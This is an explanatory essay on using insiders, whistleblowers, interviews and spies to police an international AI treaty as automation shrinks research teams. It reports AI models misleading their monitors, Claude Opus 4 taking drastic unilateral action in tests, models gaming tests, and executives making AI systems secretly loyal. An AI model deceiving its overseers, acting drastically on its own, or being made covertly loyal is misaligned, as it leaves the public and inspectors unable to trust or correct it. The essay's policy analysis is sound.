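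Defectors are more useful to inspectors than legal emigrants are, because defectors usually need a government's protection and have to offer something in return. An AI researcher who can move abroad legally doesn't need to make that bargain. Someone leaving a covert project could take a job in another country and never mention the old one. Closing the borders would make leaving harder, but anyone who still escaped would have a much stronger reason to talk.

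## What happens to secrecy when AI does most of the research?

If AI systems take over most AI research, the number of people who could expose a covert AI project might fall from hundreds to a few dozen. That hadn't happened by late 2026. AI systems were writing a lot of the leading companies' code, but the companies were still hiring.

### Replacing the people who might talk

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* discusses how an AI company might hide an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems do the research and improve extremely fast. Its author occasionally hears that such a secret couldn't last, because the work would need hundreds of people and AI company staff don't take secrecy very seriously. The essay argues that this objection fails if AI systems do the work, because a very small team of scientists could then direct thousands of AI workers.

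Secrecy would also cost less. The Soviet Union kept its atomic workers in closed cities and forbade many of them to resign, which was expensive and made people miserable. An AI system has no family to visit and can't be hired away by a rival, and its owner can record everything it does.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) applies similar reasoning to political power. Even dictators need the cooperation of soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse or speak out. A leader who replaced them with obedient AI systems would no longer face that constraint, and could develop weapons without human workers who might blow the whistle.

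Baker and colleagues want inspectors to seek out insiders, but concede that automation could make this less effective. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* adds that the decisive period might last only a few months, which would leave less time for anyone to talk. At the highest leak rate Grimes estimated, a team of 287 has a 30% chance of exposure over five years, while a team of 50 has about a 0.6% chance over six months.

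The essay still considers a secret intelligence explosion somewhat unlikely, because companies may need customers' use of a model to improve it, investors like to see a successful product, and huge data centers are hard to hide. But its assumption that companies rarely have internal models much better than their public ones is out of date. The insiders who spoke to Axios in November 2026 said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had such models. The public learned of the gap from these insiders, though, and some of them may have held jobs that automation would remove.

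### How few people can direct the work?

For example, in September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that one researcher directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote the proof in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the agents as working "largely autonomously".

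Anthropic then repeated the work with 1,000 agents, one leading and 999 helping, and no researcher steering them. They finished in 28.7 hours and produced a proof one-seventh as long.

Software engineers have had similar results. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer, supervising Anthropic's Claude, moved a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days.

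"One researcher" leaves out much of the human work. The original agents coordinated through Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng designed with collaborators at Columbia University. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of each other's work, and moving to the platform solved this. For the repeat, engineers had to give each agent its own virtual machine, because more than half of their attempts to run 100 agents on one machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Martin wrote the account with four colleagues. As with the credits for GPT-4, the headcount depends on whether it includes the people who built the tools.

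### Why a proof is easier to hand over than a model

A thousand AI agents can attempt proofs without a person reading any of them, because the proof checker Lean rejects the wrong ones. Rewriting a program is similar, because the new version can be tested against the old one.

The agents' task was enormous, but they also didn't have to decide what was worth proving. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been working on a computer-checked version of a more modern proof, explains that Anthropic's version follows an account of the argument published in 1995. For the repeat, Anthropic gave the agents 59 intermediate statements to prove and 47 results already proved in the September version.

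Developing a frontier model involves more decisions of that kind. Researchers choose which ideas to test in expensive experiments, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. They can't repeat the final training run a thousand times and keep the best result. Automatic tests help, but a model can score well by exploiting a flaw in the test, so somebody has to judge whether the model really improved.

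Other parts of the work are much easier to check. If an agent rewrites chip software, for example, a computer can confirm that the new version gives the same answers faster. Automation will therefore probably replace engineers before it replaces the people who choose the experiments. This could still shrink a team considerably, since developers have recently needed so many engineers.

Some evidence comes from model development itself. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race*, an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, "autonomously post-trained" another, GPT-5.6 Luna. Post-training, the later stage of development in which developers shape how a model behaves, is closer to the work of a covert AI project than producing a proof is. But The Algorithmic Bridge adds that many things still require human supervision.

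Automation might help a covert project more if it is trying to catch up than if it is trying to lead. A project that is catching up could aim for abilities that public models already have and test its own model against those models, so it would have less to discover for itself.

### Are research teams getting smaller?

Based on the available figures, DeepSeek and Anthropic were both adding research staff quickly in 2026. Automation may have slowed their hiring, but it had not yet caused either company's research staff to shrink.

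Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. A company that wanted only the old amount of code could have managed with an eighth of the engineers. The same cut would reduce the 287 people credited on GPT-4 to 36. This is close to the most that such a gain could save, because lines of code are a poor measure of progress and not everyone on the GPT-4 list was an engineer. Companies in a race have used the extra output to do more, but a covert project might prefer to employ fewer people.

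Google found less automation of the whole research process. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concludes that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end, and that people remained involved even where AI had taken over some of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

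The 88% figure is good evidence that people still see most of the work, but it doesn't show how many people do, because it counts changes and one engineer might approve a hundred in a day. But review takes time. Boonstra (2026), a software engineer at Google Cloud, writes that AI has moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. Reviewers have to understand what a change is for, so they are likely to belong to the informed group.

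A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build better AI, a major factor in the laboratory's progress. This is hard to reconcile with the October finding, unless the situation changed quickly or he was using the term loosely. But the article describes AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug newer AI systems. That kind of help speeds up the scientists' work, but they could still disclose it.

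It is unclear how long frontier models will need hundreds of researchers. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on an expert workshop, notes that some observers see AI's growing role in research as evidence that full automation is coming. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of recursive self-improvement by 2028 at 60%, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. Someone designing a treaty to last ten years should probably not assume that the need for so many researchers will always remain.

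### Who would still know?

Even a project with fully automated research would need some people. Baker and colleagues expect that leaders, data center staff and people who oversee the use of AI would remain. The table also includes others a large covert project would probably need.

| People who remain | What they could reveal | Could they expose the project? |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Its purpose and whether they declared it | Yes |
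| Research overseers | What the model can do and how the AI systems trained it | Yes, if they know that the work breaks a rule |
| Security staff | Which work is secret and who has access | Probably |
| Government officials | Who approved or protected the project | Yes, if someone briefed them on its purpose |
| Investors | Large spending without a matching product | Perhaps, as a suspicion |
| Data center crews | The location and size of a site | Only if the site itself is secret |
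| Suppliers | Unusual orders or an unknown delivery address | Only if someone tells them what to look for |

Raising money could make the project harder to keep secret. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* gives $10 billion to $100 billion as a rough middle estimate of the cost of an intelligence explosion, within a much wider range. Private investors would want to know what they were funding, and if a government paid instead, more officials would know. A company might avoid both problems by selling weaker models and spending the income on the secret one.

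Automating research does little to reduce the number of builders, electricians and chip makers needed. It could raise that number, since the AIs doing the research need computers to run on. But most of these people would notice nothing strange at a declared site, because a data center running AIs that do research looks much like one running AIs that answer customers' questions.

As an invented example, suppose that 10 leaders, 20 research overseers, 10 security staff and 10 officials know the secret. At Grimes's highest rate, these 50 people have about a 1.2% chance of exposing it in a year, compared with 6.8% for a team of 287. Each of the 50 would have to be nearly six times as likely to talk for the two risks to be equal.

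If AI lets a project shrink from 500 people to 50, the 50 who remain might include those most likely to expose it. Pasechnik, Alibek and Mirzayanov, who exposed Soviet weapons programs, all held senior jobs, and similar jobs would probably survive automation. In that case, replacing everyone else would barely lower the risk. But a leader who needs only 50 people can choose them more carefully, and can turn down a brilliant scientist with doubtful loyalties. General Groves felt unable to turn down Oppenheimer.

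A company that cut its staff from 590 people to 50 would also have 540 former employees who understood its methods, some of them angry about losing their jobs. Their knowledge would gradually go out of date, so inspectors would learn the most by talking to them soon after they left.

Automation could also make a single theft far more damaging, even though fewer people might be in a position to commit one. Today, someone who steals a model's weights still lacks the tacit knowledge of the people who trained it. If the model can do the research, the weights also give the thief much of what the research staff would provide. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that stolen models could improve themselves or other systems in dangerous ways.

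### Could AI systems report violations themselves?

Baker and colleagues suggest that "AI whistleblowers" could replace some of the human whistleblowers who are lost. An agreement could require developers to train their automated engineers to refuse to help violate it and to try to report any violations.

AI systems have already done something like this in staged tests. According to Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the model often took drastic action when testers showed it serious wrongdoing, gave it access to a computer and told it to take initiative. It locked users out of systems or emailed the media and law enforcement. Anthropic also warned that the model might act wrongly if users gave it incomplete or misleading information.

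Another reason for caution is that some of the unreleased models described to Axios in 2026 had misled the people monitoring them. An inspector could hardly rely on a report, or the lack of one, from a model that deceives its own developer.

False alarms could be a serious problem even with honest models. If a company gives its agents 100,000 tasks a day and one task in 10,000 leads to a mistaken report, inspectors will receive ten false reports a day from that company. The inspectors could ask for supporting documents, but checking those documents might expose the company's legitimate secrets.

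Having many agents also offers less protection than it seems to, because copies of one model will tend to behave alike, whereas human employees have different consciences and grievances. A thousand copies are close to the extreme case described earlier, in which either everyone talks or nobody does. If a developer trained the model not to report, none of the copies would.

An agent may not know that it is taking part in a violation. Like a human engineer on a large training run, it might never see what the company had declared to inspectors. To report a violation, it would also need a way to reach them. Anthropic's agents had no internet access while they worked on Fermat's Last Theorem, and software checked each command before it ran. These precautions are sensible because an agent with outside access could do harm, but they would also keep it from reporting a real violation. Inspectors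 would need a channel that the developer could neither close nor read.

The main objection is that developers could remove the reporting behavior or never add it. Baker and colleagues accept this but point out that someone would have to do it and could blow the whistle. That reply fails in a situation Forethought describes, in which a chief executive who had already replaced the staff with obedient AI systems could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal, without any other human knowing. The executive could presumably also order them to build a generation that never reports anything.

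Much therefore depends on whether the automated engineers already refuse such orders when they replace the human ones. If they do, an executive who wants to change them needs help from people, or from another model without the same safeguards. If obedient systems come first, there may be nobody left to object. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but argues that no single leader can remove government oversight or terms of service that a supplier enforces by technical means. A promise to train AI whistleblowers would be much more credible if outsiders could test the models that do the research.

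## How could inspectors and intelligence services learn from the people involved?

Inspectors could interview a developer's staff or invite them to report violations, and intelligence services could recruit spies. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence as separate methods. An interviewee, unlike a whistleblower, may reveal a violation by accident, for example by contradicting a colleague. Whistleblower programs and interviews work best if the inspected state makes its people available, but intelligence services don't need its cooperation. States could start using all of these methods fairly soon, because none requires new chips or monitoring devices.

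### How private meetings would work

Someone inside a covert project might struggle even to send a message. The state may film its staff and tamper with their computers, and encryption doesn't help a person whose screen is under surveillance. Baker and colleagues therefore propose regular face-to-face meetings in a building that inspectors control, close to the developer's offices. The process would go roughly like this:

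1. The developer sends every relevant employee to the building at regular intervals, for visits of equal length so that informants don't stand out.
2. Inspectors check that they are meeting the right people. They can look at publications and social media, test whether visitors have the knowledge their jobs require, and ask whether the team is a normal size for its work.
3. The developer puts its declarations on a personal computer, including training code and a record of how it divided its chips among projects. Inspectors take a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a file, to confirm that the declarations match those the developer has made elsewhere.
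4. The employee reads the parts about their own work. A representative of each side supervises, but neither can see the screen or keyboard.
5. The employee tells the inspectors whether the declarations fit what they know.

Even an employee who suspects nothing could expose a violation this way. Suppose a developer declares that it used a data center only to answer customers' questions in March. An engineer who remembers that half of the chips were training a new model could say that the declaration is wrong, even if the engineer had assumed the training was legal.

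To protect trade secrets, both sides would agree beforehand on what staff may disclose. An employee could describe a suspected violation and suggest where to look, but could not hand over models, data or code. They would also agree on the inspectors' questions, so that employees could tell the company if an inspector sought trade secrets. Written limits might also prevent disputes like the one at OpenAI over what its safety researchers could tell METR.

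A dishonest developer could leave its accomplices off the list. Baker and colleagues reply that the people it does send could report the omission. Those people could report that a colleague from the next desk was missing, but probably not that the list left out a separate team in another city that none of them had heard of.

It seems feasible for inspectors to meet regularly with every researcher at the top AI companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives a rough estimate of 5,000 such researchers. Four one-hour meetings a year with each would add up to 20,000 meetings. An inspector who held four meetings a day on 200 days a year could handle 800, so 25 inspectors would be enough. Suppliers are harder to cover, since TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees. Inspectors would have to meet only the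 most relevant employees and give the rest an anonymous online channel.

### Who would know about which violation?

Baker and colleagues list the employees who would have information about each type of violation. The table simplifies their list.

| Violation | People likely to have evidence |
|---|---|
| False declarations about a known project | Its researchers and engineers, the officials who ordered the deception, and anyone who helped to fool the monitoring equipment |
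| Secret use of a known data center | The people above, engineers on any legal project used as cover, and staff who manage the machines |
| A secret data center | All of the people above, plus builders, guards, maintenance crews, suppliers, and finance, purchasing and legal staff |

Better monitoring equipment would mean that more people have to know the secret. A state that wanted to defeat the equipment might need hardware security researchers, who are scarce. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps 100 to 200, including graduate students, and only a handful of groups that are very good at attacking hardware. Inspectors might be able to identify most of the leading researchers and offer each a chance to report.

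A ban on research would be much harder to police than a ban on large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis which found that around half of the new techniques used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. A project using one would have no construction crew or unusual power supply, so the researchers might be the only source of evidence.

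### Asylum and inspections under the draft treaty

The draft treaty would offer informants protections beyond confidential meetings. It covers employees, contractors, officials and suppliers, along with relatives and close associates who are at risk. Governments could not prosecute informants or cancel their visas, and would have to prevent employers from dismissing or harassing them. Confidentiality agreements would not apply to protected reports. Governments would also offer informants and their families asylum and safe travel.

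These provisions respond to a weakness in nuclear inspections. The rules of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, do not protect informants from their own governments. The draft treaty relies on some insiders fearing the AI they are building, and safer reporting would make it easier for them to act on that fear.

Governments have long given asylum to people with secret knowledge. A 1949 American law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Pasechnik and Alibek found refuge without any treaty. But asylum helps only those who can leave their country, and a government already breaking a treaty on AI may also break its promise to let informants leave.

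Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would also interview researchers who had worked on banned topics or were working on related ones, track their employment, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. A researcher's home state could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, such as bullying by an inspector, but few people would accuse their own government while its official listened. The private meetings Baker and colleagues describe would suit whistleblowers better.

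A credible tip could lead to a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. Once the treaty's Executive Council approved one, the host state would have 24 hours to grant access. But approval would require consensus, and the council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but according to Scher, no state has ever requested one.

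Scher, who also worked on the draft treaty, compares 28 ways of checking a research ban and expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against covert projects. This is an informal judgment, since nobody has tested these methods on a covert AI project. Scher also suggests sting operations, in which undercover officers offer researchers illegal work. A cheaper method is to have at least five employees from different divisions regularly certify that no banned research is under way, though Scher concedes that this would not stop a highly competent cheat.

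### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied what moved people to report wrongdoing in other fields. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Beri typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews and news reports to fill in 58 data fields. They reported results as ranges where evidence was missing. For example, 15 people had a postgraduate degree and the education of another five was unknown, so the share is 50–67%.

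| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organization at fault | At least 90% |
| Had a moral motive, possibly among others | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |

At least 43% of these people feared retaliation, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on what they reported. Inspectors could reduce that doubt by visibly following up on tips. Two of the four people who sought anonymity were later identified, both after leaking classified American documents.

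Half of the whistleblowers first complained inside their organization, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. In a covert project, an internal complaint would alert the people running it, who could then silence the employee. Regular meetings with inspectors would give staff an outside route from the start.

The sample leaves out people who discovered wrongdoing and said nothing, so it can't show how likely an insider is to talk. It also favors famous cases, which is probably part of the reason so few were anonymous. Nearly three-quarters of the cases are American, and only a fifth come from intelligence, where secrecy rules are most like those of a classified AI project. The high share of moral motives is more believable, because an earlier study of whistleblowers in the drug industry also found that integrity, justice and altruism mattered most, even though the whistleblowers could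 have received large rewards.

### Would rewards work?

Beri and Baker recommend paying informants, although money was a motive in only 27% of their cases. Only four of the 30 people reported through a process that could have paid them, so the sample is weak evidence of how well rewards work. Experiments reviewed elsewhere suggest that rewards make people more likely to report, but the evidence is mixed on whether money weakens moral motives.

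The usual model for paying informants is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects. The researcher described earlier would lose $4.5 million in unvested shares. A 30% reward would replace that sum if the employer paid a $15 million penalty, and a 10% reward would do so if the penalty were $45 million. Beri and Baker suggest a higher percentage for AI, unless penalties are already large enough. The reward must stay below the full penalty, or an employee and employer could stage a violation and split the profit.

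This model fits a company better than a state. The draft treaty would punish violations with extra monitoring, the loss of AI chips or sanctions, none of which would raise money to pay informants, so states would have to set up a fund. The draft includes no such payments, and its commentary warns that people might see them as paying citizens to betray their countries.

Rewards also attract useless tips. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 fiscal year and paid 47 people. Critics say that only 30 to 50 employees sort the tips, which would mean roughly 500 to 830 tips each per year. An AI inspectorate could discourage made-up allegations by paying only for those it had confirmed independently, as Baker and colleagues propose, but it would still need enough staff to read every tip.

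### Do existing laws protect AI whistleblowers?

Some places legally protect people who report dangers or violations, but mainly when they report to domestic authorities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the most serious safety risks. They can report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but the act doesn't list foreign governments or international inspectorates. Its special protection also doesn't cover an ordinary engineer who happens to discover a secret training run.

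The draft treaty notes that the European Union's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report infringements of the act. Staff can report to national authorities or to EU bodies. But breaking a separate treaty would not necessarily infringe the AI Act, which exempts systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes. A covert state project would probably be exempt.

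The US SEC's whistleblower program covers violations of securities law. An employee might be able to use it if a company misled investors about its AI work, but not just because the company broke a treaty. So an international agreement would need its own protections, and each country would have to write them into domestic law. Otherwise an employee who spoke to foreign inspectors could be sued or prosecuted for revealing secrets, even if the treaty allowed the disclosure.

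### Could an interviewer spot a lie?

Interviews could catch people who don't intend to confess. Inspectors might ask ten engineers separately what their team did last March and compare the answers. To hide something, all ten would have to remember the same false story in enough detail to answer questions about meetings, failures and deadlines. Interviewing two or three well-prepared people would reveal much less.

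Machines seem unlikely to detect lies reliably soon. The CIA and the National Security Agency require all staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that these are reliable for screening. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, cites an AI system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, and expects it to do worse in the field.

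Even a lie-detection system that was right about 98% of liars and 98% of honest people would produce many false alarms. If inspectors interviewed 5,000 researchers, ten of whom were lying, it would catch about ten liars and wrongly flag about 100 honest people, so only about one in 11 of those flagged would be lying. Scher thinks even a weak signal could help inspectors decide where to look next. Baker and colleagues accept that better lie detection would strengthen interviews but don't recommend developing it, because governments could abuse it.

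### Does AI make spies more useful?

Mulligan, a RAND researcher who served in the CIA until 2014, argues in the agency's journal that AI will make intelligence from human sources more important. As AI makes satellite images and intercepted data cheaper to collect and analyze, more countries will have them, so they will give less of an advantage. Well-placed human sources will remain hard to get. AI will also flood electronic channels with convincing fakes. If a state generated ten fake phone calls for every real one, an inside source could help analysts tell which were real. And if AI makes electronic messages less secure, spies can still hand over information in person or leave it at an agreed hiding place.

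Mulligan also thinks AI researchers may be unusually open to recruitment, because many have mixed feelings about their work. Some might respond to an appeal to help the West beat China. Others worry more that AI will destroy humanity, and Mulligan would have recruiters tell them that only the United States can ensure careful development. A researcher who thinks American companies are reckless too would be unlikely to find that convincing. An international inspectorate could make a more neutral appeal by asking for help enforcing rules that bind both sides.

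The same technology makes spying more dangerous. Cameras and drones can follow a suspected intelligence officer, and AI can search the recordings for a brief encounter with a source. SCSP's *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), a white paper from an American think tank, describes AI as both an "existential challenge" to traditional human intelligence and a rare opportunity. Inspectors holding scheduled meetings would largely avoid this danger, because only the content of the meetings would be secret.

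AI can also help a source lie. Someone with a plausible job title could use a chatbot to invent a secret project and produce fake documents to support it. An inspectorate that offered money or asylum would attract such people, so its staff would need to check their stories, for example by visiting the site or comparing the claims with chip sales.

Mulligan admits that intelligence from human sources loses value overall as fewer people have access to secrets. The argument is only that one more piece of information from a human source may still decide a contest when both sides have equally good satellites. That seems right, but it doesn't help much if automation leaves a covert project with 50 carefully chosen people, none of whom will talk.

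Inspectors would probably depend on national spies. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Giving an international body its own spies would create new risks for every member, so the draft treaty would instead have a central office receive what governments choose to share. Countries without strong intelligence services could rely on the United States and China to watch each other. This would work only if the country that found a violation wanted to reveal it.

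### What if everyone involved is loyal?

The most serious objection to relying on insiders is that a government planning to cheat would presumably involve as few people as possible, vet them thoroughly and keep them under surveillance. Baker and colleagues concede that every accomplice might then lie successfully, and that rewards and protections might not overcome a determined effort to keep them loyal.

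One reply is that the loyal group still depends on outsiders, such as suppliers and accountants, who may notice that the declarations are false. Financial records, for example, are harder to forge if an accountant can speak privately to an inspector. This reply is strong for a project hidden inside a working company but much weaker for one at a military base that already has its own chips and power supply.

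Another reply is that a ban would change who was willing to join. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and social stigma would cut frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. But the people still willing to do it would be the most committed or the most obedient, and so less likely to report it.

Insiders may stay silent out of loyalty, so their silence should reassure inspectors only a little. Suppose inspectors think there is a 20% chance that a country has a covert project. If such a project would produce a credible report in 30% of years, a year without one lowers their estimate to about 15%. If it would produce one in only 5% of years, the estimate falls to about 19%.

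Some planners would therefore rely mainly on finding the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarizes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to monitor each other's data centers. The group estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips through sales records and the size of big data centers, without depending on informants. The group assumes that China would hide the other 1.5% and use them to train dangerous military AI. It calculates that this AI would take more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage.

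Ten years would give insiders more time to talk. At Grimes's highest leak rate, a team of 287 would have about a 50% chance of being exposed in that time, and a team of 50 about 12%, but at his lowest rate the chance is close to zero. Tracking chips would therefore allow more time for someone to come forward, but a treaty would be safer if it could work even if nobody came forward for ten years.
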